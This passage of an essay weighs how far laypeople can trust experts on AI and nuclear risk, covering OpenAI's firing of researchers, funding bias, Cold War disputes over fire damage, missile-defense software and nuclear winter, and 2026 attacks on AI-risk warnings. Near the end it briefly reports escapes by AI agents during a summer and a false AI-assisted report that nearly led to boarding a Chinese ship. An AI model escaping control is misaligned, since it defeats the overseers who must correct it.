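Both sides have an interest in being believed, since OpenAI was under intense scrutiny over safety and the researchers have careers to protect. The facts they agree on are consistent with either account. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation as it went along, so Korbak may quite possibly have broken a rule as the company understood it while acting properly by the norms he knew. The company's findings would settle a lot, but it hasn't released them.

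OpenAI's history doesn't settle the question either. It dissolved one safety team in May 2024, another that October and a third in February 2026, according to TNW. In August, TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated a Financial Times report that a fourth team's work had gone to other groups before the company sold shares to the public. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded that team. This record makes the researchers' account somewhat easier to believe, though companies also reorganize for ordinary reasons. In OpenAI's favor, it had invited METR in, and METR then published a detailed report on an embarrassing failure.

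For outsiders who rely on laboratory staff to learn how models fail, OpenAI's motive for firing the three may matter less than the effect on the employees who stayed. If those employees believe that talking to outside evaluators is risky, they will talk less, even if the firings were justified. The three say in their letter that this is already happening. Their claim is plausible, but they no longer work there, and employees who have gone quiet are hard to count.

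None of the three worked on nuclear weapons, but the case is relevant because a general who wants to know whether a model is reliable would need candid answers from people in their position.

### Testing the argument from bias

People who distrust institutional experts usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. Experts depend on institutions for money, jobs or access.
2. Those institutions favor some conclusions over others.
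3. Dependence makes experts likelier to reach the favored conclusions, whether or not they are true.
4. So outsiders should discount what the experts say.

The first premise is true of nearly everyone in this debate. A tenured professor or a retired officer with a pension depends on institutions less than an analyst on a one-year contract, but even the professor needs access to officials and invitations to meetings.

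The second premise is true in general but often unclear in a particular case. A bomber manufacturer benefits from advice to buy more bombers, but it's much less obvious what it would want experts to say about AI in early warning. It might want to sell the software, or it might fear that a scandal over a false alarm would hurt its other business. Anyone using the argument has to say which conclusion the funder favors. On a topic like automation bias, showing that the arms industry pays the experts isn't enough.

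The third premise is the hardest to establish. Egeland and Pelopidas's interviews support it, and studies in other fields, such as the one on cancer drugs that Goldman cites, found large differences between sponsored and independent work. But nobody seems to have made the same comparison for nuclear policy. The sample of 45 think tanks can't provide it, because if all of them take the money, there is no group without it. A researcher could still check whether think tanks that depend heavily on contractors reach different conclusions from those that get only a little money from them.

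It is also uncertain whether funding changes experts' views, because funders look for people who already agree with them. Egeland and Pelopidas mention the Heritage Foundation, which took money from the missile maker Raytheon and called for new nuclear weapons. Heritage has since told the Quincy Institute that it no longer accepts money from the defense industry, but its analysts still argue for a stronger nuclear arsenal. So Raytheon's money probably wasn't the reason for their views, though it may have helped them reach a larger audience.

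If the three premises hold for an expert on some question, it follows only that the expert's word is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, not that the expert is wrong. Concluding that a claim is false because of its source is the genetic fallacy, and defenders of experts often accuse critics of committing it.

An expert's funding matters when listeners have to take her word for a claim, but not when they can check it themselves. Suppose an analyst at a think tank that Northrop Grumman funds argues that bombers are safer than missiles because a president can call them back. Anybody can check whether bombers can turn around, so it is irrelevant who pays the analyst. But suppose she says that she has seen the secret test results and is confident that the new warning software works. The listener now has only her word, so anything that affects her knowledge or honesty is relevant, including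 who pays her. Doubting her on those grounds is not a fallacy, just as it isn't one for the driver with closed eyes in Goldman's example to lose confidence on seeing the blindfold.

Michael Hartmann, who worked for a conservative foundation for almost 20 years, told the Quincy panel that information about a think tank's funding is "relevant but not dispositive". This seems right, but it leaves open how relevant that information is.

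### How much to discount

Suppose experts have to judge whether AI warning tools are safe, and half the tools are. An independent expert is right 80 percent of the time, whether the tool is safe or dangerous. Out of 100 safe tools and 100 dangerous ones, this expert calls 80 of the safe tools and 20 of the dangerous ones safe. The likelihood ratio of "it's safe" is therefore 80/20, or 4, and a listener who started at even odds should now be 80 percent sure that the tool is safe. A warning that a tool is dangerous also has a likelihood ratio of 4.

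Now suppose the manufacturer pays the expert, who withholds half of all warnings and calls those tools safe instead. The expert now calls 90 of the safe tools and 60 of the dangerous ones safe. The ratio falls to 90/60, or 1.5, so the reassurance is only weak evidence, and the listener should be only 60 percent sure that a tool is safe.

The expert still warns about 40 of the dangerous tools and 10 of the safe ones, so the ratio for a warning is 40/10, or 4, the same as before. On these numbers, testimony against a funder's interest carries the same weight as before, though people often say it deserves extra.

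A warning that could lose an expert a contract is stronger evidence if the expert withholds mistaken warnings more often than correct ones. This is plausible, because an expert will probably risk a contract only when the evidence is strong. Suppose an expert has correct warnings about 80 dangerous tools and mistaken warnings about 20 safe ones, but withholds half of the correct warnings and four-fifths of the mistaken ones. That leaves warnings about 40 dangerous tools and 4 safe ones, so the ratio of correct to mistaken warnings rises from 4 to 10.

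| Expert | Ratio for "it's safe" | Listener's confidence that it is safe | Ratio for "it's dangerous" | Listener's confidence that it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4 | 80% | 4 | 80% |
| Funded, buries half of all warnings | 1.5 | 60% | 4 | 80% |
| Funded, buries mostly mistaken warnings | 1.6 | 62% | 10 | 91% |

Financial pressure could also make the warnings an expert publishes less reliable. If correct warnings threaten a big contract and mistaken ones don't, the expert may withhold more of the correct ones.

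Some of the testimony about AI and nuclear war goes against its sponsors' apparent interests. A group that campaigns on the dangers of AI co-hosted the Federation's roundtable, yet the Federation published Austin Long's judgment that AI in early warning adds only a modest risk of false alarms. The Forecasting Research Institute has taken money from donors who worry about catastrophes, yet it published the superforecasters' low estimate of nuclear risk beside the experts' higher one. This suggests that the sponsors did not dictate the results. The worry about filtering remains, since sponsors can let experts answer freely and still choose the question.

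Readers can adjust for a funder's influence only if they know who the funder is. On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025) reports that only 35 percent of the North American think tanks that answered a survey disclose who funds them, compared with 67 percent in Asia. If a think tank won't name its donors, readers can't tell whether its reassurance is worth 4 or 1.5. Treating such a group as independent just because no conflict is visible would reward it for hiding its donors.

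### Do the critics pass the same test?

The people who expose conflicts of interest also have employers, funders and careers. The Quincy Institute says it wants to expose the dangers of an overly militarized foreign policy, so it benefits from finding that arms makers fund its rivals. It also publishes Responsible Statecraft, so the investigation of the posture commission and the think tank database are less independent of each other than they look. Quincy gave itself four stars out of five in its own transparency ranking, though it disclosed in a note that it employs the people who did the ranking.

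Quincy also overstates its best evidence. Its brief says that Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed dozens of current and former think tank staff, but they interviewed only nine analysts. The error serves Quincy's interests, though that doesn't prove bias.

Egeland and Pelopidas guard against funder influence better than most. They explain in *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis* that their research program refuses money from both nuclear weapons stakeholders and antinuclear activists. The European Research Council, a public body that awards grants after peer review, paid for their study. Their definition of stakeholder funding excludes research councils, even those of nuclear-armed states, and so excludes their own funder. This is reasonable, since peer reviewers have less at stake than a defense ministry does, but a think tank funded by Norway's foreign ministry might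 say it has an equally good reason to be excluded. They also did not count money from groups that want to abolish nuclear weapons. They believe there is very little of it, and one of the grant managers who told them so worked for a progressive foundation.

Examining critics' own interests doesn't refute them. Anyone can look up whether Northrop Grumman appears on the Hudson Institute's donor list, so the interests of the person who first pointed it out don't matter. Critics' interests matter more when they estimate how much the money has changed what experts conclude, because readers must rely on the critics' judgment and on interviews that nobody else can check.

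The test also shows why a general distrust of institutions helps so little. If a reader trusts every expert less by the same amount, the balance between those who disagree stays the same. A reader who stops trusting experts altogether has no reason to believe the researchers who say that funding causes bias. Egeland and Pelopidas write that they still value and rely on the work of many of the think tanks they studied, and that close relations with a government can even help an analyst with some questions.

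## Who was right in earlier disputes over nuclear experts?

Critics accused nuclear experts of missing something important long before AI became a concern, and some of those disputes are old enough to show who was right. Three well-documented ones were about whether American war planners should have counted fire damage, whether anybody could trust the software for a missile shield, and whether smoke from a nuclear war would cool the planet.

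### Fire damage

A nuclear explosion over a city knocks buildings down with its blast wave. It also starts fires, both through the heat of the fireball and by breaking things like gas pipes. If enough fires merge, they can form a firestorm, which sucks in air from all sides and burns almost everything inside it. For about half a century, American war planners carefully calculated blast damage but left out fire damage.

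Lynn Eden, a researcher at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), tried to explain this in her 2004 book, *Whole World on Fire*. She wrote that a firestorm "would extend two to five times farther than blast damage" (CISAC, *Lynn Eden's book offers hot lessons from Cold War*). If so, the government built far more warheads than its own plans required. In her opening example, a 300-kiloton weapon explodes over the Pentagon and fire engulfs 45 to 60 square miles (Atomic Archive, *Whole World on Fire*, 2005).

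Eden thinks organizations get better at solving the problems they already recognize, and so become worse at noticing others. In the 1930s, American air officers committed themselves to precision bombing of particular factories, so they needed to know what an explosion does to a particular building. After 1945 the government hired engineers who understood how structures respond to shock, but no comparable experts on fire. These engineers measured blast at the nuclear tests of the 1950s. In a review of *Whole World on Fire*, Cunningham (2005) quotes the physicist Theodore Postol, who complained that everything had burned down while the engineers worried about whether a nail had come out of a wall. Each test improved the blast data, which made blast an even more natural basis for the next war plan.

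The main challenge came from Harold Brode, a physicist who had spent the first decades of his career studying blast for the government. By the 1980s, he and a few colleagues had a method for predicting fire damage. Officials asked whether the difference in damage was worth the time and money, and kept putting off a decision. Vice Admiral Michael Colley later said that "fire is gravy", since an attack would already be devastating without it. According to CISAC's *Whole World on Fire*, the military nearly included fire predictions in its war plans in the early 1990s but decided against it.

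In a Physics Today review of *Whole World on Fire*, the physicist Peter Zimmerman (2005) objected that no skilled planner would explode the bomb as low as Eden did in her example, because a higher explosion spreads the blast further. He also wrote that blast had destroyed a much larger area of Hiroshima than fire had, and that nobody could calculate mass fires reliably before the 1980s.

Zimmerman got the size and height of Eden's bomb wrong, and apologized. But in *Book Review on Fire* (2005) he repeated his objection to the height, this time with the right numbers. Comparing the blast from two bombs fairly means scaling their heights by the cube root of the ratio of their yields. Eden's bomb was about 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, which exploded at about 1,800 feet, so it should explode about 2.7 times as high, at roughly 5,000 feet. Eden had it explode at 1,500 feet. Brode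 replied that a low explosion makes sense against the Pentagon, which has important offices underground.

The objection weakens Eden's example more than her case against the planners. The distance at which blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the yield. If we ignore absorption by the air, heat weakens with the square of the distance, so the distance at which a bomb can start fires grows with the square root of the yield. For a bomb 20 times as powerful, blast reaches 2.7 times as far and heat about 4.5 times as far, so fire matters more as bombs get bigger. Zimmerman agrees that very large weapons are "primarily wide-area incendiaries", and many of the weapons in American plans were far larger than the Hiroshima bomb.

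It is harder to say whether planners could have predicted fire damage well enough to use the predictions. Another group of researchers thought they couldn't. In *Response to My Critics* (2006), Eden says she believed Brode and Postol because they reasoned from simple physics, explained where the other side went wrong, fitted the historical data and did not exaggerate. She admits that she lacked "the luxury of closure" and chose to treat the science as settled. That now looks too confident, because the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found that existing models can't capture how fires start and spread in complicated cities, and that old urban fires may be a poor guide to modern ones.

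Even so, leaving fire out meant treating its effect as zero, which nobody believed. A planner who must be certain of destroying a bunker can reasonably ignore damage that might not happen, but ignoring it is a mistake when estimating how many warheads the country needs or how many people an attack would kill. Two insiders, Brode and the weapons-effects specialist John Lewis, denied in Physics Today's *Book Review on Fire* that there had been a conspiracy, as Eden did herself. But both supported her history, and Lewis said his own community had lapsed into "group-think".

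### Missile defense software

In 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative, nicknamed Star Wars, was supposed to shoot down Soviet missiles, partly from space. Computers would have to find the missiles, tell warheads from decoys and aim the weapons, all within minutes.

In May 1985 the Pentagon office in charge of antimissile defense asked the computer scientist David Parnas to join a nine-member panel on the project's computing problems, which paid each member $1,000 a day. Parnas resigned on June 28 and sent 17 pages of memos explaining why, according to The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985). He had worked with the military as a consultant to the Office of Naval Research and had a secret clearance. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas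 (1985) wrote that his conclusions were "not based on political or policy judgments".

He argued that a few tests show less about software than about most other things engineers build. A bridge that holds a heavy truck will also hold a slightly lighter one, but a tiny change in a program's input can trigger an error that no earlier test revealed. Programmers therefore make large programs reliable mainly by using them and fixing what goes wrong. Nobody could use a missile shield in realistic conditions before the Soviet Union attacked, and during the attack there would be no time to fix it. Nobody could even write down exactly what the software had to do, because the Soviet Union would choose its decoys and tactics to confuse the program.

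Parnas claimed that nobody could ever have good enough reason to trust the software, though he did not claim to know that it would fail. He told a congressional committee the same thing in December (Gordon, 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*).

The rest of the panel replied in a report that month. It agreed that a single, tightly controlled system would be a mistake, but thought the software was feasible if each battle station in space could fight mostly by itself, because engineers could then test one station and work out how the whole system would behave. Parnas answered that the stations would need each other's data to track so many targets, so testing one would not show how they worked together. Both sides were at least arguing about the right question, which was whether tests could show how the whole system would behave. Computer scientists were divided too. The *Statement on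 SDI* (1985) quotes Science magazine on the "controversy within the computer science community" that the resignation had exposed.

Most of the public argument was about physics. In 1987, for example, a panel of physicists reported that every candidate laser and particle beam needed to become at least a hundred times better before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defense. According to the historian Rebecca Slayton's book *Arguments that Count* (Penguin Random House), the government's leading science advisers were for decades physicists who had no way to analyze the risks of software, so they assessed the radars and missiles instead. Advisers could speak with authority about a catastrophic software failure only after computing had become a science of its own.

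In *Disciplining Technopolitics*, Slayton calls the experts' forecasts "disciplined projections", meaning predictions that follow a field's accepted mathematical rules. A physicist could calculate how much brighter a laser had to be, but Parnas had no equation for how likely the program was to fail. This made his warning easier to set aside, although it may have been the more serious one. Eden describes a similar pattern among the engineers who measured blast.

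The government never built the system, as Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, so nobody found out whether it would have worked. Money and the end of the Cold War contributed to that outcome at least as much as software did. Parnas was probably right that no realistic test was possible, and the profession has since come to take that kind of risk seriously. His "never" is harder to defend, because computers can now check proofs that a program meets its specification on a scale that wasn't possible in 1985. But such a proof can't show that the specification accounts for what an enemy will do.

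### Nuclear winter

In December 1983, five scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published a study in *Science* on how smoke from burning cities would affect the climate. If soot rises into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, it can stay there for years and block sunlight. In the study's main case, a 5,000-megaton war, land temperatures fell to about −20°C within a month (Scouras, Ice and Proper, *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, 2024). The model was crude because its only dimension was height, so it had no winds or coastlines.

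Sagan (1983) went well beyond the study in Foreign Affairs. He wrote that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence" than others, then raised the possibility of human extinction and called for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals. He put the threshold for a climatic catastrophe at 500 to 2,000 warheads, at a time when the superpowers had tens of thousands.

The best scientific reply came from Thompson and Schneider (1986), two climate researchers who had been working on the problem. In *Nuclear winter reappraised*, they used a model with winds and oceans and found much less cooling than the original study had, a result people soon called "nuclear autumn". They wrote that the original study's global apocalyptic conclusions now had "a vanishingly low level of probability".

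The predicted "autumn" cooling would come during the growing season. In February 1986 Schneider told a meeting that a severe war might leave July temperatures in the middle of the United States somewhere above 50°F (10°C), compared with about 75°F normally. Corn hardly grows at 50°F. So although the reply made extinction look very unlikely, famine was still possible.

The political attacks were less careful. Edward Teller, a physicist who helped invent the hydrogen bomb and supported Star Wars, called Sagan a "propagandizer". Seitz (1986) reported in *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, published in The Wall Street Journal, that the campaign had paid a public relations firm $80,000 and that its organizers had chosen who reviewed the study at a closed meeting. Seitz also wrote that the journal Nature had called the research "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". The words appeared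 in Nature, but *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016) attributes them to the climatologist Kerry Emanuel, so they were one scientist's opinion and not the journal's.

Some of Seitz's criticisms were about the science, and he was right that the model was too simple. He was wrong to compare its assumptions to 40 coin tosses that all had to come up heads. An assumption can be wrong in either direction, so some of the errors may cancel out, and this seems to have happened. Turco, Toon and colleagues revisited their own study in *Climate and Smoke* in 1990. They now thought cities held less wood to burn than the earliest estimates had suggested, but that burning it would produce five or six times as much soot and that rain would remove less of the soot. They estimated that northern land would cool by an average of 10 to 20°C in summer. They had an obvious interest in finding that they had been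 right, though other assessments in the late 1980s gave similar figures.

Sagan's judgment faced one real test. Before the Gulf War of 1991, he warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might rise high enough to damage harvests in Asia. Iraqi troops set more than 600 wells on fire, but most of the smoke stayed low and the serious effects were regional. This is only weak evidence about nuclear war, because oil fires in a desert differ from a burning city. But it suggests Sagan was too ready to believe smoke would reach the stratosphere.

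The main uncertainty is still whether soot from the fires would rise high enough to last. In 2007 researchers using modern climate models estimated that a war between India and Pakistan would cool the world by about 1.25°C for several years, and one between the United States and Russia could cool it by 7 to 8°C. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, studied an India–Pakistan war and found no nuclear winter. It used the same climate model and war scenario as an earlier study that had found a cooling of up to 1.6°C. The results differed because the Los Alamos team simulated the fires in detail, and less soot rose high enough to last. The other side replied that the simulated fire was not typical of a densely populated South Asian city.

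Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, argues that scientists have split according to who employs them. Universities and civilian agencies find severe cooling, while the weapons laboratories stress the uncertainties. This is partly right, but the pattern is looser than Ross suggests. When the Livermore weapons laboratory repeated the exercise in 2020, its researchers found more cooling than Los Alamos had, although it ended sooner than in the earlier study. A layperson who predicted Livermore's result from its history as Teller's laboratory would have been wrong.

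Congress asked the National Academies to review this research, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, paid for the review, published in June 2025. The committee ran no models, did not estimate how much cooling any particular war would cause, and mostly avoided saying which studies were better. But it said that many older studies had assumed unrealistically large wars, with tens of thousands of powerful warheads, compared with 2,000 in its own largest scenario. It found the greatest uncertainties in how cities burn and in how people and economies would respond, and it recommended that different teams run their models on the same inputs. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

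The studies largely agree that the world would cool substantially if a lot of soot reached the stratosphere, but they disagree about whether that much would get there, so estimates of the overall danger vary widely. *A non alarmist model of nuclear winter*, which combines results from both sides, gives a large nuclear war only a 20 percent chance of cooling the land by at least 1°C and a 1 percent chance of cooling it by 4°C or more.

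### Insiders and critics compared

In all three disputes, the critics were right that the experts had left something out or had no way to check it. Their claims about how large the effect was, or about what would never be possible, were weaker.

| Dispute | What the critics said was missing | Was it missing? | What is still unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire damage | Fire, in estimates of what a bomb destroys | Yes, for about five decades | That planners could predict fire as well as blast |
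| Missile defense software | A realistic test of the whole system | Yes, though the panel hoped to test the parts | That nobody could ever build software worth trusting |
| Nuclear winter | Smoke, in estimates of what a war would do | Yes, until 1982 | How much soot would reach the stratosphere |

The fire and smoke cases are also connected, because planners who did not calculate how much of a city would burn had no reason to ask where the smoke would go. The chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks published the first study of that smoke in 1982, almost four decades after Hiroshima.

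Most of these critics were insiders of some kind, so these disputes don't show that outsiders judge better than insiders. Brode had worked on weapons effects for the government all his life. Parnas sat on the panel he criticized, and three of the five scientists who wrote the 1983 study worked for NASA. The critics differed from the people they criticized mainly in what they had studied. It may therefore be more useful to ask whether an expert has studied the part of the problem in dispute than whether the expert works for the government.

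### What a layperson could have noticed

Newspaper readers in 1986 could not have checked a fire model or a climate model, but they could have asked the experts what their numbers left out, and the answers would have helped them decide whom to trust. War planners who said "fire is gravy" were conceding that their estimates left out real damage. The missile defense panel gave a better answer when asked how it would test the software, which was a reason to take it more seriously than the planners. The same question is useful for an AI early warning tool, because a count of its false alarms doesn't show how officers will respond to them.

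It would also have helped to separate what a critic had published in a scientific journal from what the same critic said in magazines. Seitz pointed out that Sagan, in Foreign Affairs, had quoted a sentence about mass extinction from a companion paper in Science, but that the published version did not contain it. Any reader near a good library could have checked this. The discrepancy was a good reason to doubt the talk of extinction, but not that smoke blocks sunlight.

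Researchers who revised their own estimates toward the middle were probably the best guides. Thompson and Schneider had studied nuclear winter before they played it down, and the temperatures Schneider projected were still low enough to ruin a harvest. A layperson who followed them in 1986 would have concluded that the danger was serious, uncertain and almost certainly short of extinction, which is still a reasonable reading of the evidence 40 years later.

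An expert's fame would have been a poor guide to who was right. Seitz quoted the physicists Richard Feynman and Freeman Dyson, who both thought badly of the 1983 study. They were far more distinguished than most of the people working on smoke, but neither specialized in it. Motives were not a much better guide. Sagan wanted disarmament and Teller wanted more weapons research, which is a reason to check their claims but not evidence of how high soot rises. Parnas gave up $1,000 a day, which is good evidence that he was sincere but much weaker evidence that he was right.

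These signs are also easier to pick out now than in 1985, when a reader would have come across many other critics who asked good questions and turned out to be wrong.

Three chosen cases can't show how often critics of nuclear experts are right. People remember these disputes largely because the critics had a point. Eden wrote a book about fire because the planners' neglect of it was so puzzling, and objections that experts quickly answer are less likely to get a book. Experts have correctly answered some objections, such as Teller's worry early in the Manhattan Project that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not.

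Choosing cases this way can have a large effect. Suppose critics raised 100 serious objections during the Cold War and were right about 10 of them. If historians wrote about 8 of the 10 correct objections and only 2 of the 90 wrong ones, the critics in their books would be right 80 percent of the time, when the true figure was 10 percent. To find the real rate, somebody would have to list the objections before knowing how they turned out, for example by collecting every written dissent from Pentagon advisory panels over a decade. Nobody seems to have done this, and many of the dissents are probably still secret.

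## How do people attack and defend "so-called experts" in public?

In April 2025 the conservative British commentator Douglas Murray defended expertise in a New York Post column with a headline about "so-called" war experts. A week earlier, on Joe Rogan's podcast, he had complained about guests "who have appointed themselves experts who are not experts" and who talked for hours about Gaza and Ukraine. Another guest, the comedian Dave Smith, called this "quite anti-democratic in spirit". Smith said that outsiders like himself had been right about school closures in the pandemic when the credentialed experts were wrong. In *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, the Norwegian journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025) uses the dispute to introduce a study of how reporters choose whom to believe.

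People who argue about AI and nuclear war seem to rarely use the phrase "so-called experts", but they make the same accusation in other words. Many recent examples date from September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that its builders believe AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who still works there, agreed and put the odds above 10 percent. Both of them, and most of the people who attacked them, were talking about AI in general, not nuclear war.

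### What the critics allege

The simplest accusation is incompetence. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) put "AI researcher" in quotation marks and noted that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for "all of four months". The psychologist Gary Marcus also rejects the extinction claims, but he defended Coxon in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), pointing out that Coxon had previously spent over two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

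When listeners have to take an expert's word for a claim, the expert's competence matters in judging whether it is true. How much competence the expert needs depends on the claim. An employee can find out what colleagues are afraid of in four months, but no job teaches how AI would kill eight billion people, even in three years. Marcus similarly distinguishes what Coxon is in a position to know from what he isn't, and complains that the media rarely make this distinction.

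Philip Ball, a science writer, makes a stronger version of the charge in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). He argues that famous AI researchers speak with authority about things they haven't studied. Geoffrey Hinton's claims about consciousness dismay cognitive scientists, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind dismays drug developers by predicting that AI could end all disease within a decade or so. Unlike most critics, Ball applies the same standard to alarming and hopeful claims. But the article's standfirst goes too far in calling AI workers "less reliable commentators, not more", since they know better than almost anyone how the models fail.

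A second accusation is that the experts have been wrong before. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, lists some failed predictions. In 2004 Bill Gates said spam would disappear within two years, and about fifteen years ago Elon Musk said a man would walk on Mars within ten. Past errors are a reason to doubt a new prediction only if the same people made them or used the same methods, so Gates's mistake about spam is no reason to doubt Hubinger. The list also leaves out predictions that came true and predictions that expected too little of technology. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, for example, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress.

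Jones also writes that there is no evidence of AI improving itself. That claim is too strong, because AI developers warned in July that they could be close to automating their own research.

Critics also say that experts are paid or partisan. According to Marcus, people on the right called Coxon a Democratic operative without real evidence. P. W. Singer raises the issue of funding more politely in the AI Frontiers article denying that AI will start a nuclear war. Singer writes that millions of dollars in grants have paid for scores of studies on AI's readiness to use nuclear weapons, and names ten funders, including the agency that looks after American nuclear warheads, the Pentagon, Anthropic, the MacArthur Foundation and the Future of Life Institute.

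Singer doesn't claim that the money changed anyone's findings. These funders want very different things, so it would be hard to say which way their money could have swayed the results. The list is better evidence that money influences which questions researchers ask. Accusing someone of being motivated by money or party doesn't show that their claim is false.

The charge that experts exaggerate to get attention combines two claims, that their estimates are too high and that they want attention. Jones makes both, calling the warnings "self-promotion masquerading as self-criticism". Ball thinks Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but that Hubinger seems to have had no basis for the 10 percent figure. Ball's criticism is more useful because Hubinger could answer it by explaining where the number came from.

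CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* makes a more scholarly version of the charge. It objects to the 2023 statement that put extinction from AI beside nuclear war. A nuclear attack has sudden and extreme effects, and CISAC argues that equating AI with it encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. Because this argument is about an analogy, readers can judge it without knowing anyone's motives.

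Finally, critics accuse experts of taking over a decision that belongs to other people. In *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm*, an article in the right-wing magazine The New American, Dragu (2026) asks whether warnings about AI are an excuse for "global control". Smith, who opposed American support for Ukraine and for Israel's war in Gaza, made a similar complaint about foreign policy. Dragu suspects a hidden motive, but Smith's complaint could be right even if every expert were honest and correct, because knowing how dangerous a war is doesn't give anyone the right to decide whether to fight it.

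### The president's "hoax"

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay calling for slower AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the proposal. Two days later, President Trump wrote on social media that the idea of AI seizing control and wiping out humanity was "a HOAX", according to *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. None of the reported posts mentioned nuclear weapons.

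Trump used several of the accusations together. He suggested that the people who want limits on AI had also warned about climate change, which he called a hoax as well. This argument from past error fails because the climate scientists were not wrong. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026) reports that he called opponents of AI and data centers traitors and said Amodei was "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". He also claimed the decision for himself, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

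"Hoax" is a stronger word than "mistake" because it implies that the people giving the warning know it is false. To support it, Trump would have needed evidence that Amodei doesn't believe what he wrote. Instead he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". That question doesn't fit well with alleging a hoax, since people rarely invent a story that would ruin them. Jones explains the same warnings as free advertising. Trump and Jones can't both be right about the motive, and neither explanation shows whether AI is dangerous.

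In November, Trump told CBS that AI's risks could be managed and that "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). A risk that can be managed is a real risk, so this is hard to reconcile with his "hoax" posts of September 14. But his position had changed less than this suggests. The headline of *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) records him saying on September 13, the day before those posts, that he was not against some guardrails. Even in the posts themselves, he boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

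A voter who treats the president's word as evidence about AI would therefore have had to change their mind twice in two months, although Trump gave no new facts about the technology either time.

### The charge of distraction

In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026), Sam Biddle, a reporter at The Intercept, accuses the technology industry, politicians and the press of fearing the wrong thing. He compares the summer's escapes by AI agents to a disastrous missile test, in which humans press the button and the missile veers off course. People took these accidents as a sign that computers might develop bad intentions, but the stories about how AI would end humanity stayed vague. Some involved a new bioweapon, and others involved thousands of agents hacking all vital infrastructure at once. Hardly anyone seemed to ask whether the Pentagon could cause a catastrophe with AI, even after CNN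 reported that a false AI-assisted report had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

Of that autumn's attacks on AI experts, Biddle's is the most closely connected to nuclear war. The charge is about attention. It does not show that the experts are wrong, because AI agents and the Pentagon could both be dangerous. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether one worry crowds out another, using three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants who read headlines about AI destroying humanity became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation.

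This is good evidence against a simple version of the charge. But the experiments measured what readers worry about, not how editors divide up space or how senators use a hearing. None of the present harms they covered were military either, so Biddle could still be right about newsrooms.

Biddle is less careful about nuclear war, the danger he prefers to emphasize. He writes that the ship episode could have led to human extinction. That would have required the boarding to start a fight, the fight to become a nuclear war, and the war to kill everyone. Even the most pessimistic studies of nuclear winter leave that last step in doubt. Biddle should spell out these steps, as he asks people who warn of rogue AI to do for theirs.

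Ball and Singer also say the public is paying attention to the wrong things. Ball wants more attention paid to fraud and deepfakes, Biddle to the military, and Singer to arms races and fast missiles. People who call an issue a "distraction" often seem to mean that it isn't their own priority.

### The Pentagon and "A House of Dynamite"

The clearest public fight over nuclear expertise in recent years was about Kathryn Bigelow's 2025 film *A House of Dynamite*, not AI. In the film, a single nuclear missile is heading for Chicago, and the military fires two interceptors that both fail. The defense secretary, told that they had about an even chance of hitting it, asks whether a coin toss is what $50 billion buys.

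On October 16, 2025, the Missile Defense Agency wrote an internal memo so that its leaders would not be "surprised" if the film *A House of Dynamite* came up in conversation, according to Bloomberg's report in The Japan Times (2025). The agency accepted that the interceptor misses in the film for dramatic effect, but wrote that real tests "tell a vastly different story" (Tilly, 2025, *A House of Dynamite director claps back at Pentagon criticism*). It said its own interceptors had "displayed a 100% accuracy rate in testing for more than a decade".

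Laura Grego, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, has followed the system for years and helped write a report on it for the American Physical Society. In *A House of Dynamite Gets It Right*, Grego (2025) replied that the system had been tested only three times in the last decade and 20 times over 25 years, and that about half of those 20 tests had failed. Senator Edward Markey's letter to the defense secretary (Markey, 2025) gives the physicists' figure of 11 successes in 20 tests, or 55 percent.

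Both percentages can be correct. If the last three tests all succeeded, the first 17 produced 8 hits, or 47 percent. The agency can reasonably say that today's interceptors are better than those of 2005, but three hits are weak evidence of a 100 percent success rate. A system that hits 55 percent of the time would hit three in a row about 17 percent of the time (0.55³), and one that hits 90 percent of the time would do so about 73 percent of the time. The three hits therefore favor the better system by a little over four to one, which is some evidence of improvement.

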